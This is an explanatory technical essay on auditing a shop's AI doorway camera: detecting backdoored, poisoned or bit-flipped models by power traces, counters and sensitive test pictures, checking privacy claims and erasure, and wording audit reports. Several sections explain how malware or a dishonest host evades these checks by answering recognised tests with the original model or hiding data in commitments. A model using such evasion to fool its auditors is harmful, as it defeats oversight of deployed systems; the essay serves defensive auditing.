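A match doesn't show how the output was produced. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about checks of activations, which they say give evidence of "reconstructability" and not of "generation authenticity". Like a zero-knowledge proof, a match doesn't show which chip or computer ran M, whether the camera acted on the result, or whether the picture came from the sensor.

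## Can outside measurements reveal a changed model?

An auditor can check the camera's records by rerunning the model, but can also observe the camera while it works. Changing a network's weights changes the numbers the processor handles, which slightly alters how much current it draws, may alter how it uses memory, and sometimes alters the answer. An auditor who recorded all three while the camera was running M can look for differences later, without relying on a hash or log from the camera's own software.

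### Comparing power traces with Michscan

In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) tried this with small neural networks on an STM32F303RC, a microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor. They put a 10-ohm resistor in the power supply and measured the voltage across it 96 million times a second. The resulting curve is called a power trace.

While the device is still trustworthy, the user prepares a reference:

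1. Run the model 500 times on one randomly chosen test input, and record a trace each time.
2. Filter out everything except a narrow band around 225 kHz, where this chip's trace reflects the computation. Without the filter, single traces were too noisy to distinguish an altered model from the original.
3. Choose one trace at random as the reference, and calculate how closely each of the other 499 correlates with it.

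To check the device later, the user runs the same input five times, filters the new traces and correlates them with the reference. This gives five new similarity values to compare with the 499 old ones.

The Mann-Whitney test makes this comparison using only the order of the values. Suppose there are four old values, 0.91, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.96, and two new ones, 0.71 and 0.74. If nothing has changed, the new values are equally likely to take any two of the six places in the ranking. Only one of the 15 possible pairs of places puts both at the bottom, so the probability of that result is 1 in 15. With 499 old values and five new ones, there are about 266 billion possible sets of places, so five new measurements can be enough to give a very small probability. Michscan reports an alteration if the probability falls below a threshold, which the paper gives as 10⁻⁵ in some places and as 10⁻⁵%,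 a hundred times lower, in others.

Paul and Zuzak tested four networks: one recognised spoken keywords, one sorted pictures into two classes, one classified small colour pictures and one read handwritten digits. They made 100 altered versions of each network for each of three kinds of alteration, and also tested each unmodified network 100 times, for a total of 1,600 cases. The table shows how many cases Michscan classified correctly by measuring only the network's final layer.

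| Model | Weights changed | Correct with three measurements | Correct with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained to misclassify inputs with a hidden trigger (BadNets) | The whole network | 282 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Fine-tuned on wrong labels (poisoning) | Final layer | 219 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Damaged by a bit-flip attack | Four in the final layer | 67 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Unmodified | None | 195 of 400 | 400 of 400 |

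Ten measurements also gave no errors. In a further test, Paul and Zuzak changed an entire early layer of the digit network, one weight in that layer or one bit. Michscan detected all 300 changes.

### What "no observed false positives" implies

A false positive is an unmodified model that Michscan reports as altered. Michscan produced none in 400 cases, but that would still happen about 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.75%. At that rate, a camera that ran the check every hour would produce a false positive every five or six days on average. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ implies a rate of 1 in 100,000, and Paul and Zuzak would have needed about 300,000 cases without a false positive to confirm a rate that low.

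With three measurements, Michscan wrongly flagged 205 of 400 unmodified devices, which is a reason for caution. A valid test with this threshold should wrongly flag at most about one in 100,000, however many measurements it uses. Paul and Zuzak explain that the test needs at least five measurements to be valid, but too few measurements should make a test miss alterations, not raise false alarms. Either the threshold was different in those runs, or the new traces differed systematically from the reference traces even though the model was the same.

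Such a difference could easily arise in a shop. Five measurements taken within a few seconds are made at the same temperature, so if the camera is warmer than it was on the day of the reference, all five may shift together. The test would correctly detect a change in the traces, even though the model was the same. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that Michscan can't distinguish an alteration from a failing component or a change in the environment.

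### Malware that restores the reference

Michscan always uses the same test input, because a different picture would produce a different trace. It therefore provides no direct evidence of which model processes the camera's ordinary pictures. Malware that recognises the test input could run M for the test and M′ the rest of the time. Paul and Zuzak rule this out by assuming that the device has no room for a second program. But in the bit-flip attack only four weights differ, so malware could store the original four in a few bytes, rather than a complete copy of M, and put them back when the test begins. The small amount of code needed to do this might alter the trace if it ran during the measurement.

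In the experiment, the device sent a signal before and after each layer so that the traces lined up. Malware could send those signals at misleading times, so an auditor should trigger the recording from outside the device. Paul and Zuzak suggest starting it when the test input arrives.

A power trace can reveal only the code that runs during the recording. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) studied altered firmware on a microcontroller that encrypts data. They trained a detector only on traces from the unmodified firmware. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of normal traces, it caught 93.2% of traces from firmware with four alterations at once. When they tested the alterations separately, it caught 99.8% of traces with an added delay, 52.6% with a flipped bit in the output, and none with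 a hidden command that the test never called. Similarly, a routine that uploads the shop's pictures at night would leave a daytime test trace unchanged.

Malware can also imitate normal power use. In *Hiding in Plain Sight?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2022) wrote malware for Arm microcontrollers that evaded several types of power-based detector on different hardware. They did not test Michscan, but their result shows that an unchanged power trace is weak evidence against tampering by an attacker who has studied the monitor.

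### VERA and the processor's own counters

Many processors have hardware performance counters, which record events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory. *VERA* (Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered slightly to make an unmodified network give a wrong answer. Such a picture can activate different parts of the network and so change the counts.

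Suppose ordinary pictures produce counts between 47,000 and 49,500. The device measures a count v for each run, publishes a commitment to it, and proves in zero knowledge that

47,000 ≤ v ≤ 49,500.

The model's owner learns that the committed number is in the normal range, but not the number itself, which might reveal something about the picture. A proof of this is much simpler than a proof of the whole inference, so the owner can check it in milliseconds.

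Chatterjee and colleagues tested VERA against adversarial inputs on two standard collections of small images. VERA doesn't address altered models. A network with the same layout but different weights usually performs the same number of multiplications, so its counts might well stay in the normal range.

The proof also doesn't show where v came from. Malware on the camera could ignore the counter, commit to 48,000 every time and produce a valid proof, just as it could sign the hash of a model that it didn't run. VERA therefore helps when the software is trusted but the input is suspect, such as when a visitor wears a pattern designed to confuse the classifier. To use it against malware, the auditor would need a counter that sends its value through a channel the malware can't alter.

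### Choosing pictures that expose a change

The auditor can also send test pictures to the camera and compare its answers with M's. Most alterations leave most answers unchanged, so researchers look for pictures whose answers change easily.

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, call them sensitive samples. Let f(W, x) be the network's scores for picture x with weights W. They search for a picture that maximises

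S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

which adds up the squares of how fast each score changes with each weight. The search starts from an ordinary picture and adjusts its pixels step by step, while keeping the result close to the original.

Suppose a network with a single weight w reports "somebody entering" whenever w·x₁ − x₂ is positive, and malware lowers w from 2 to 1.9. For the input (5, 1), the score falls from 9 to 8.5 and the class stays the same. For (1, 1.95), the score falls only from 0.05 to −0.05, but the class changes. An auditor who sees the scores should therefore send (5, 1), while one who sees only the class needs (1, 1.95).

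One picture can't test every weight, because when a neuron outputs zero, the weights that multiply its output don't affect the answer. Zecheng He and colleagues therefore choose a small set of pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible. In their tests, fewer than ten pictures detected known attacks more than 99% of the time, even when the service returned only the most likely class. Inactive neurons also limit Michscan, because measuring the final layer can't reveal a changed weight that doesn't affect the calculation for the test input.

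### Why a sensitive picture gives itself away

He and colleagues assume that an attacker can't tell a sensitive sample from an ordinary picture. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) show in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that an attacker can use the sample's sensitivity to do so. They consider a company that hosts a customer's model, secretly serves an altered version, and keeps the original to answer anything that looks like a test. Malware on a camera could do the same.

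The attacker creates an altered model at random and runs each incoming picture through both it and the original. If the two classes differ, the attacker treats the picture as a test. Suppose this happens for a share s_F of test pictures and a share s_G of ordinary ones. The average of the attacker's success rates on the two groups is then

(s_F + (1 − s_G)) / 2 = (1 + s_F − s_G) / 2.

An attacker guessing at random whether a picture is a test picture or an ordinary one would be right half the time. The attacker can do better if altering the model changes the class of test pictures more often than ordinary ones. With test pictures chosen by the IBSF method, the altered models in the experiment changed the class of 45.8% of test pictures and 7.1% of ordinary ones, which gives the attacker a success rate of about 69%.

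Practical detectors did much better. Hoque and colleagues trained them on the values inside the network during a single run and, for one of the methods, on simple image statistics as well. They tested five ways of choosing pictures on three types of network and three sets of pictures, with 30 altered models for each combination. The table shows the average number of pictures the auditor needs to see ten changed classes when the attacker knows the auditor's method.

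| Test pictures | Recognised as tests | Needed if the attacker does nothing | Needed if the attacker answers recognised tests with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF, near the point where several classes meet | 99.9% | 22 | 61,400 |
| SDBF, where scores change steeply between classes | 100% | 20 | At least 450,000 |
| SSF, He and colleagues' approach | 99.8% | 77 | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck, made with a generative model | 98.1% | 34 | 2,602 |
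| MiSentry, optimised against altered copies | 96.1% | 48 | 1,651 |
| Ordinary pictures | 1.2% | 141 | 143 |

Ordinary pictures are therefore the best choice against this attacker, and 221 of them give a 95% chance of at least ten changed classes. This assumes that 7% of answers change, which is an average over many alterations, including crude ones. Malware that misclassifies only every tenth visitor changes far fewer answers, so the auditor would again need thousands of pictures.

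Making the test pictures harder to recognise doesn't solve the problem. Hoque and colleagues designed a method called MAZE that keeps the network's internal values close to normal. Detectors recognised only 60.5% of its pictures, but the altered models changed the class of just 7.2% of the pictures MAZE had successfully modified, almost the same as for ordinary pictures. Keeping the method secret doesn't help by itself either, because the attacker can train a detector on all five methods. Such a detector recognised between 90.8% and 100% of the test pictures. Secrecy helps only if the attacker hasn't trained on the auditor's method or a similar one. A detector trained on MiSentry alone recognised only a quarter of PublicCheck's pictures, and 66 PublicCheck pictures were then as effective as 221 ordinary ones. Other combinations protected the auditor less, and detectors trained on one of the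 first three methods in the table recognised at least 95% of pictures from the other two.

Malware on the shop camera may not need a detector to recognize test pictures, because they would arrive through a data connection, while real ones come from the sensor. The auditor could hold a printed test picture in front of the lens, but the lens, the cropping and the sensor's noise would probably destroy the picture's finely adjusted pixel values. The auditor could also walk through the shop door, which is a cruder test, but malware can't easily distinguish the auditor from a customer.

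### Exact scores instead of chosen pictures

If the camera returns its exact scores, the auditor has less need for sensitive pictures, because changing the weights can alter the last digits of an ordinary picture's scores even when the class stays the same. This check requires a chip that always gives the same bits for the same input.

In *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran a model that turns text into vectors on a Hailo-8L, a low-cost NPU attached to a Raspberry Pi 5. The outputs for 256 passages were identical across five repetitions, across three batch sizes and after restarting the program. An auditor could record such outputs while M is known to be installed, then require later outputs to match exactly.

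The reference has to come from the same chip, because Feretzakis and Papaspyridis didn't test whether two chips of the same model agree. Comparing the NPU's output with an ordinary floating-point calculation would need a tolerance of about 38°, which is wider than the INT8 tolerance that exposed nearly every question in their earlier tests.

Even an exact match shows only that the camera could still run M when the auditor asked. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who presents the approved language model for the check and runs another one the rest of the time. Its system prevents this with a secure enclave and a hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating system that monitors the memory holding the running model. A camera without an enclave would need some other protected component to do this.

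### Access, ageing and updates

The methods suit different situations because they need different access and their references go out of date for different reasons.

| | Power trace (Michscan) | Processor counter (VERA) | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the auditor needs | A probe on the power supply, but not the weights | Software on the device that reads the counter and makes proofs | A way to submit pictures, and M or its recorded answers |
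| Temperature and ageing | Can cause false alarms | Effect not reported | Little effect unless the hardware makes errors |
| After a software update | New reference traces for each device | Probably a new normal range | New answers if the model or its arithmetic changes |
| If malware imitates the reference | Fails if malware restores M for the test | Fails if malware invents the count | Fails if malware recognises the test |

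The best figures on ageing come from research on stealing encryption keys, where an attacker also compares a device's power use with a stored reference. *On the Resiliency of Protected Masked S-Boxes Against Template Attack* (Anik, Danger and colleagues, 2024) simulated circuits that had aged differently from the one used for the reference. After 20 weeks at 105 °C, the attacker needed about 12.5% more traces for an unprotected circuit. For one protected circuit, the increase was 193% after ten weeks. These figures don't transfer directly to neural networks, but they show that the effect depends heavily on the circuit. Michscan's correlation is unaffected by a uniform rise in power or a change of scale, so it should remove some of the drift, but not changes in the shape of the trace.

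Software updates are a more frequent problem. Thummala and colleagues warn that new firmware, another compiler or a different clock speed or voltage may require a new reference. In *From Capture–Recapture to No Recapture* (2025), Vedros, Vakanski and colleagues are trying to avoid re-recording after each update. For now, a vendor with thousands of cameras would have to remeasure every one whenever it retrained the classifier, because Michscan's reference is specific to one device.

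The reference also has to come from the right model. Paul and Zuzak assume that the model is unaltered when the customer buys it. If the vendor had installed M′ from the beginning, the reference would come from M′ and every later trace would match it. An auditor who suspects the vendor would have to install M on the camera before recording the reference. With test pictures, the auditor can instead calculate the expected classes from an inspected copy of M.

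## How can it be shown that the data stayed private?

Power traces, reruns and zero-knowledge proofs all give evidence about the camera's answer. But the vendor also promised that pictures never leave the camera, and that promise combines three separate claims:

- The inference was local, meaning that the camera itself ran the classifier.
- The verifier learned nothing about the picture except the result.
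- Nobody else received a copy of the picture, or of anything that reveals what was in it.

A correct result doesn't show that inference was local, that the auditor never saw the picture, or that nobody else received it. If the camera sends each picture to the vendor's server, which runs M and returns the class, the result is correct although inference wasn't local. If the auditor confirms the class by rerunning M, the auditor has seen the picture. A camera can also run M itself, give the auditor a valid zero-knowledge proof, and send the same picture to an advertising company. A proof of execution such as VAPE's shows that inference was local because it ties the run to one device, but other software can still read the sensor before or after that run.

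### Faces in twelve shopping malls

In 2018 the Canadian mall owner Cadillac Fairview used software in the digital directories of 12 malls to estimate the age and gender of people standing in front of the screen. The company told regulators that all processing was local and that it retained only the anonymous estimates. It also submitted a report by an engineering professor who had examined parts of the program's code and concluded that the software reported no personal information.

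According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), the investigators copied records from a directory and obtained the supplier's database. They found that the directories had sent the supplier 5,061,324 numerical representations of faces, each with a time and a camera identifier. The supplier couldn't say why it had collected them, because the programmer responsible had left. The investigators found no sign that anyone had used the representations to identify people.

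Outside a test phase, the pictures themselves stayed in the directories, which overwrote each one within milliseconds. A promise that "pictures never leave" would have been literally true, but it would not have covered data computed from the pictures. The shop camera's vendor should therefore promise that nothing computed from a picture leaves either, apart from the count.

Such leaks can begin as convenience features. Eufy advertised its cameras with the words "No Clouds or Costs", but MacRumors' *Anker's Eufy Cameras Caught Uploading Content to the Cloud Without User Consent* (2022) reports that they uploaded thumbnails to the cloud to illustrate notifications on the owner's phone.

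### Auditing an operating system's AI features

An AI feature built into an operating system can access far more data than a doorway camera can. Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local inference determines only where the computation happens. A meeting assistant that runs entirely on a laptop can still combine a calendar entry with private email, store what it infers, and later include it in a message to a colleague.

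One proposal is to audit each feature separately, rating what it reads, combines, keeps, and passes on, and who is accountable for it as updates change it. Level 0 requires evidence that a control is missing. Level 1 means a general control, level 2 a control specific to the feature, and level 3 an enforced control that somebody has tested, including after updates. If the evidence leaves an important point open, the rating is "undetermined".

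| Feature | Reads | Combines | Keeps | Passes on | Accountability and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models (on-device language model for apps) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute (requests sent to Apple's servers) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore with Gemini Nano (on-device language model for apps) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
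| Microsoft Recall (searchable snapshots of the screen) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

Chung and Badhe based these ratings on 24 public sources and didn't test how any of the systems behave. Their strongest evidence was an outside examination of how Apple prepares its servers, which didn't cover what the AI service does with data. In a trial of the method, one author and one colleague rated the features separately and agreed on 19 of 20 ratings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because 12 of the 20 ratings were in categories where every feature got the same rating. Both raters work for Google, which makes one of the four features. They disagreed only on a rating for Google's feature, and the published table uses the less favourable one.

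The method also assumes that the company behind the operating system doesn't deliberately steal data or forge evidence, so it can't settle an auditor's doubts about the vendor's honesty. Its most useful part is a set of proposed tests. An auditor could plant a code word in private email that the meeting assistant has no permission to read, then look for it in the assistant's output. To test deletion, the auditor would delete a note and search everywhere it might survive, including summaries, search indexes, caches and logs. Chung and Badhe warn that finding nothing doesn't count as a pass unless the auditor knows which places the test covered.

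### How a hash can give the input away

The shop camera's signed records contain H(x). Nobody can reverse the hash, but anybody can hash a guess and compare.

Suppose a sensor reports a whole number from 0 to 999, and its log contains the hash of each reading, written as text. One entry begins with a665a459. An outsider hashes every possible reading:

| Reading | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
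| 0 | 5feceb66 |
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| … | … |
| 123 | a665a459 |

The reading was 123. At a million hashes a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage, trying all 1,000 values takes a millisecond.

Larger sets of possible values are not much safer. In a 2024 post, staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, noted that a computer can recover a Social Security number from its hash in seconds. They also described a 2015 case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through their phones. Nomi hashed each phone's identifier, but the same phone always produced the same hash, so the hash still identified the phone.

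A 28 × 28 pixel picture has far too many possible values for anyone to try them all, though someone who already has the picture can confirm it. The camera's output has only three possible values, so publishing H(y) reveals the class.

The remedy is a salted commitment. For each reading the device generates a new random number r of 32 bytes, keeps it secret, and publishes

c = H(r, x).

To test whether x is 123, an outsider now also has to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. In an audit, the device reveals r and x for the chosen record, and the auditor checks that H(r, x) equals c. *Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (2021) uses a variant that hashes the content and the salt separately and then together, which lets a server sign a commitment to a post without learning its contents.

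The word "salt" comes from password storage, where a salt protects less. Websites keep it next to the hash, as *Hash chaining degrades security at Facebook* (2025) explains, so it only stops attackers from reusing hashes of earlier guesses. An attacker who knows the salt can hash each new guess with it, according to *Passwords* (2020). With only 1,000 possible readings, hashing them all would take another millisecond, so the device must keep r secret until the audit.

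It must also choose a new r for every record. If it used the same r for all of them, revealing r for one record would let the auditor work out all the other readings from one table of 1,000 hashes. If the vendor wrote a random number generator whose output it can predict, it can read every value in the log.

### Did anything leave the device?

An auditor can look for leaks in four main ways, and each has gaps.

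| Evidence | What it excludes | A route it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No network permission | A direct internet connection by the app, if the operating system is intact | Another app that has the permission |
| Packet capture | Uploads over the monitored connection during the capture | A later upload, or a second connection |
| Source review with a reproducible build | Upload code in the reviewed program | Other software, or code that the program downloads later |
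| Physical isolation | Any transmission during the isolation | A memory card that someone removes, or an upload after reconnection |

**Missing permission.** AccretionLink's app has no internet permission, and neither do the features in Android's Private Compute Core, a closed-off part of the system that captions speech and recognises songs. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) explains that Google removed the permission so that outsiders could check claims about network use. Anyone can read the list of permissions an app requests. But the features still need model updates and contribute to training, so they use a separate program that has network access. Google publishes that program's code and restricts which other programs the features can contact. An auditor also has to check that program and the rules that let some derived data leave.

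Without such restrictions, another app can send the data out. Reardon, Feal and colleagues ran more than 88,000 Android apps and monitored what they sent (*50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, 2019). Software libraries from two companies, Baidu and Salmonads, saved a phone's identification number to shared storage, where apps without permission to read the number could pick it up. Thirteen apps did this during the tests, and 159 contained the necessary code. Such a gap is typical because running a program shows only some of what it can do, while reading its code also turns up things it may never do.

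Researchers usually capture an app's packets by sending its traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The captures are often short. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) describes recording only the tested app's traffic, for two minutes while the app is idle and three minutes of simulated use. Longer captures may add little for ordinary apps. In hour-long sessions with three apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset, *AVP-Inspect* (2026) found no new kinds of request after the first 20 minutes.

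But an upload can wait much longer than an hour, sometimes for an innocent reason. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant that answers questions on a phone without internet access, then sends its stored conversation records when the phone reconnects. A capture made while the phone was offline would be empty.

The test set-up can also produce an empty capture. In *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games* (2026), the proxy recorded nothing when the phone was in flight mode, as expected, but it also recorded nothing when an ad blocker was running. Some apps detect testing, and three of the 16 health chatbots in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) wouldn't run in the test environment. Before trusting an empty capture, the auditor should send a known test upload and check that the equipment records it.

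The auditor can record the shop camera's traffic at the router and measure how much data left that way, even without decrypting it. If the camera sends 720 hourly reports a month, each of 200 bytes, at most 144 KB left through the router. That is too little for a copy of every picture, but enough for 183 pictures of 784 bytes each. A hidden mobile data connection would bypass the router.

**Source review.** An auditor who reads the source code also has to know that the camera runs a program built from it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets the same bits, so the auditor can compile it and compare hashes. A measured startup can then show that the camera loaded that program. The review has to cover all the code, but the professor in the mall case had seen only parts of it. Reardon and colleagues cite research in which about 30% of apps loaded some of their code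 while running, and a review of the installed program could miss that code.

**Physical isolation.** A camera with no radio and no network cable could show its count on a small display for the shopkeeper to copy down. This is the strongest of the four, but only while the camera stays isolated. If it stores pictures, a technician who replaces the memory card can take them away.

Malware can also hide data in messages that the camera is allowed to send, such as the salted commitments in the log. To leak one byte of a picture, the malware tries different values of the salt r until the first byte of c = H(r, x) equals that byte, which takes 256 attempts on average. If the camera publishes one commitment per second, a 784-byte picture leaks in about 13 minutes. All the commitments are valid and look random. Keeping the log on the camera and sending one hash a day would reduce the leak to a few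 bytes a day.

### Blocking the leak instead of looking for it

*Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) argues that attestation, proofs of execution and proofs of erasure all provide evidence only after the picture may have leaked. It proposes an alternative, VERSA, which adds a small circuit to a microcontroller to stop software from reading the sensor unless a trusted controller has authorised it.

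The controller issues a token that allows one run of a specific program. The run must be complete and undisturbed, as in VAPE, and the program erases its working data before it finishes. If anything interferes, the circuit resets the device, which erases the data as it restarts. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues formally verified the design, which protects the reading even if malware controls all the other software.

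In the shop camera, only the approved classifier could then read a picture. But VERSA needs a new chip, and its prototype uses the same family of tiny processors as VAPE. If the vendor holds the controller's key, it can also issue tokens that authorise a program that uploads pictures, so the auditor should hold the key instead.

### Can a device prove that it deleted something?

Even if the camera signs the statement "I deleted picture 417", the picture may still exist in a backup, on a server or elsewhere in the camera. Evidence from a single event can support the claim "M produced this class", because the claim is only about that event, but no single message can cover every place where a copy of a picture could be. According to the Mozilla Foundation, uploaded thumbnails remained accessible after eufy owners deleted the footage in the app.

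Better cryptography doesn't solve this for ordinary data. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) compares an encrypted file to a locked safe, and notes that someone who returns the file, unlike someone who returns the safe unopened, may have kept a copy to open later. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) points out that a certificate can show at most that one copy was deleted. A certificate can show that the data itself was deleted if the data is encoded in quantum states, which in general can't be copied. This doesn't help in the shop, because the camera can copy the sensor's ordinary data before encrypting it.

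A proof of secure erasure makes a smaller claim that a device can support. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a simple version:

1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory.
2. The device stores it, which overwrites whatever was there.
3. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and measures how quickly each answer arrives.

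A device that secretly kept something has no room for all the random data, so it will eventually lack a block it is asked for. The time limit prevents it from fetching that block from a distant helper. Earlier designs had to isolate the device instead, by jamming its radio or putting it in a metal cage.

The proof can leave a small part of the memory unaccounted for. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives an example with 8 KB of memory, 71 questions and a one in 1,000 chance of successful cheating. In that case, the proof guarantees that 90% of the memory was erased. The other 10% is about 820 bytes, enough to keep one of the camera's 784-byte pictures. More questions would shrink this remainder.

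Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers. All were feasible, although slow devices took several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. The protocols are designed to remove malware before a reinstallation, not to make data unrecoverable by a forensic laboratory. For the shop camera, a successful proof would show that the tested memory no longer holds last month's pictures, apart from the small remainder. It would not rule out copies on a separate memory card or copies sent from the camera before the test.

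### How much does the auditor have to see?

Checking the count makes the pictures less private. Reruns show the auditor pictures of some customers. They also require the camera to keep its pictures until the draw instead of erasing each one immediately, and anyone who breaks in during that time can take them. Looking for leaks also exposes data, because an auditor who decrypts the camera's traffic can read any personal data in it. Chung and Badhe note that audit logs are private data too and need their own limits on access and storage.

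The auditor can reduce this exposure by rerunning M in the shop, on a computer with no network connection, and taking away only the number of mismatches. They can also send their own staff through the door and ask for those pictures, which keeps strangers out of the sample if nobody else is in view. But staged visits aren't a random sample, and malware could treat them differently if it recognised the staff.

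With zero-knowledge proofs, the auditor sees no pictures. At Bionetta's speed on an iPhone 14 Pro, proving 300 sampled results would take 68 minutes. But the camera would have to store the pictures until it had made the proofs. Neither a proof nor a rerun would stop it from sending them to someone else in the meantime.

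## What may an auditor write in a report?

An auditor who has examined the shop camera must tell the landlord how far to rely on its count. Accountants already have standard wording for such reports. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2013) governs reports on subjects other than past financial results and defines two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to give an opinion in positive form, such as "the November count is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and writes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the count is materially wrong. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) compares reasonable assurance to an audit of a company's accounts and limited assurance to a review of them. Even reasonable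 assurance falls short of certainty, partly because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

One report can contain both levels, because the auditor may give a separate conclusion on each aspect of the subject. This suits the camera, because the evidence for the count is much stronger than the evidence for privacy.

The standard also distinguishes what the auditor tested from what the vendor's management stated. The auditor must ask the vendor to confirm in writing that it has handed over all relevant information. The auditor must then compare the vendor's statements with the other evidence and consider whether the signers were in a position to know. An auditor who seriously doubts the signers' integrity must also reconsider how reliable the rest of the evidence is.

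Similar rules cover experts. If the vendor relies on its own expert, the auditor has to assess that person's competence and objectivity and understand what they did. In the shopping mall case, this would have meant asking which parts of the code the professor had read. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on experts whom the auditor hires, such as a cryptographer, for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

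### Evidence and its appraisal

Birkholz and colleagues make a related distinction in attestation between a device's evidence, which is only a set of claims about itself, and the verifier's verdict on those claims. The verifier reaches its verdict under a stated policy, and the relying party then applies its own policy to that verdict.

In the toy example of a measured startup, "the register contains 601" is evidence. "The camera started with approved software" is the auditor's appraisal, which is right only if 601 is the correct reference value. The landlord decides whether to base the rent on the count. A label such as "verified camera" does not distinguish the evidence, the appraisal and the decision, so the report should state the reference values, who supplied them and how old the evidence was.

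The report should also describe the attacker. Oesch and colleagues argue that a meaningful security claim includes the attacker's resources, such as time, equipment and the number of captured devices. For example, "secure against someone who controls the operating system but has not opened the housing" is much more informative than "secure against tampering".

### Sentences the evidence supports

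The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence supports when its result is favourable.

| Evidence | Strongest supported sentence | Assumptions | Tempting but unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | "The camera's key signed this record before the auditor received it." | Only the camera has the key | "The model named in the record produced the output." |
| Measured startup | "This camera started with these programs." | The startup code and security chip work, and the reference values are right | "These programs were still unaltered at noon." |
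| App or device attestation | "Apple or Google vouched for this app or device at this time." | The company's check works and no attestation key has leaked | "The app's classifier produced this number." |
| Proof of execution | "Program F ran to the end on this device and produced this output." | The protecting hardware works and nobody has extracted the key | "The output is correct." |
| Response-time check | "The tested memory held the expected program during the test." | The auditor knows the exact hardware, and no other computer helped | "The camera ran this program last month." |
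| Zero-knowledge proof | "M gives this class for the committed picture." | The circuit is correct and nobody kept the setup secrets | "The camera ran M." |
| Reruns of a random sample | "With 95% confidence, fewer than this share of the records differ from M's answers." | The camera committed to its records before a random draw | "The pictures show everyone who came in." |
| Power trace | "The test input produced a trace that matches the reference." | The reference came from M under similar conditions | "M processes the camera's ordinary pictures." |
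| Test pictures | "The camera gave M's answers to these pictures." | The auditor's copy of M is the right one | "The camera gives M's answers to all pictures." |
| Network capture | "At most this much data left through this connection during the capture." | The equipment recorded everything | "No picture left the camera." |
| Source review | "The reviewers found no code that uploads pictures." | The reviewers read all the code | "The camera runs this code." |
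| Proof of erasure | "The device overwrote at least this share of the tested memory." | No nearby device helped it answer | "The pictures no longer exist." |
| Vendor's statement | "The vendor states that the camera has no second radio." | The signatory can speak for the vendor | "The camera has no second radio." |

### Auditing the camera for November

Suppose the vendor reports 14,400 visitors for November, and the landlord and the auditor agree that an error of 5% would be material. The shop opens for ten hours a day and the camera takes one picture per second, which makes 1,080,000 pictures in the month. Each visitor appears in one picture. For now, the auditor trusts the vendor. They carry out four procedures:

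1. **Signed records.** Every evening the camera sends a signed checkpoint. At the end of the month, the auditor checks the full log against all 30 checkpoints, using a public key recorded at installation, and finds nothing missing or altered.
2. **Measured startup.** The camera restarts every night and sends a TPM quote. All 30 quotes match the values that the vendor published.
3. **Reruns.** After each checkpoint, the auditor sends a random number, and an agreed rule uses it to select pictures. The camera keeps those and deletes the rest. At the end of the month, the auditor runs M on the selected pictures in the shop, on a laptop with no network connection, and gets the recorded class every time.
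4. **Network capture.** On seven unannounced days, the auditor's equipment records the camera's traffic at the router. The camera sends 60 KB in total, enough for 76 of the 252,000 small pictures it took on those days.

A sample of 300 pictures from the whole month with no false records would not be enough here. It would limit false records to 1%, but 1% of 1,080,000 is 10,800, or three-quarters of the number of reported visitors.

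Sampling the two kinds of error separately works better. Any missed visitors are among the 1,065,600 pictures that the camera did not class as "entering". If the auditor checks 4,500 of those and finds no errors, the error rate is at most about 0.067%. That limits missed visitors to about 710, or 4.9% of the count, just under the agreed 5%. If the auditor also finds no errors in 300 of the pictures classed as "entering", there are at most about 143 false entries. Each limit holds with 95% confidence. The large sample exposes few visitors, because nearly all of its pictures show an empty doorway. If as many people leave as enter, about 60 of the 4,500 show somebody leaving.

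The auditor can now write an opinion:

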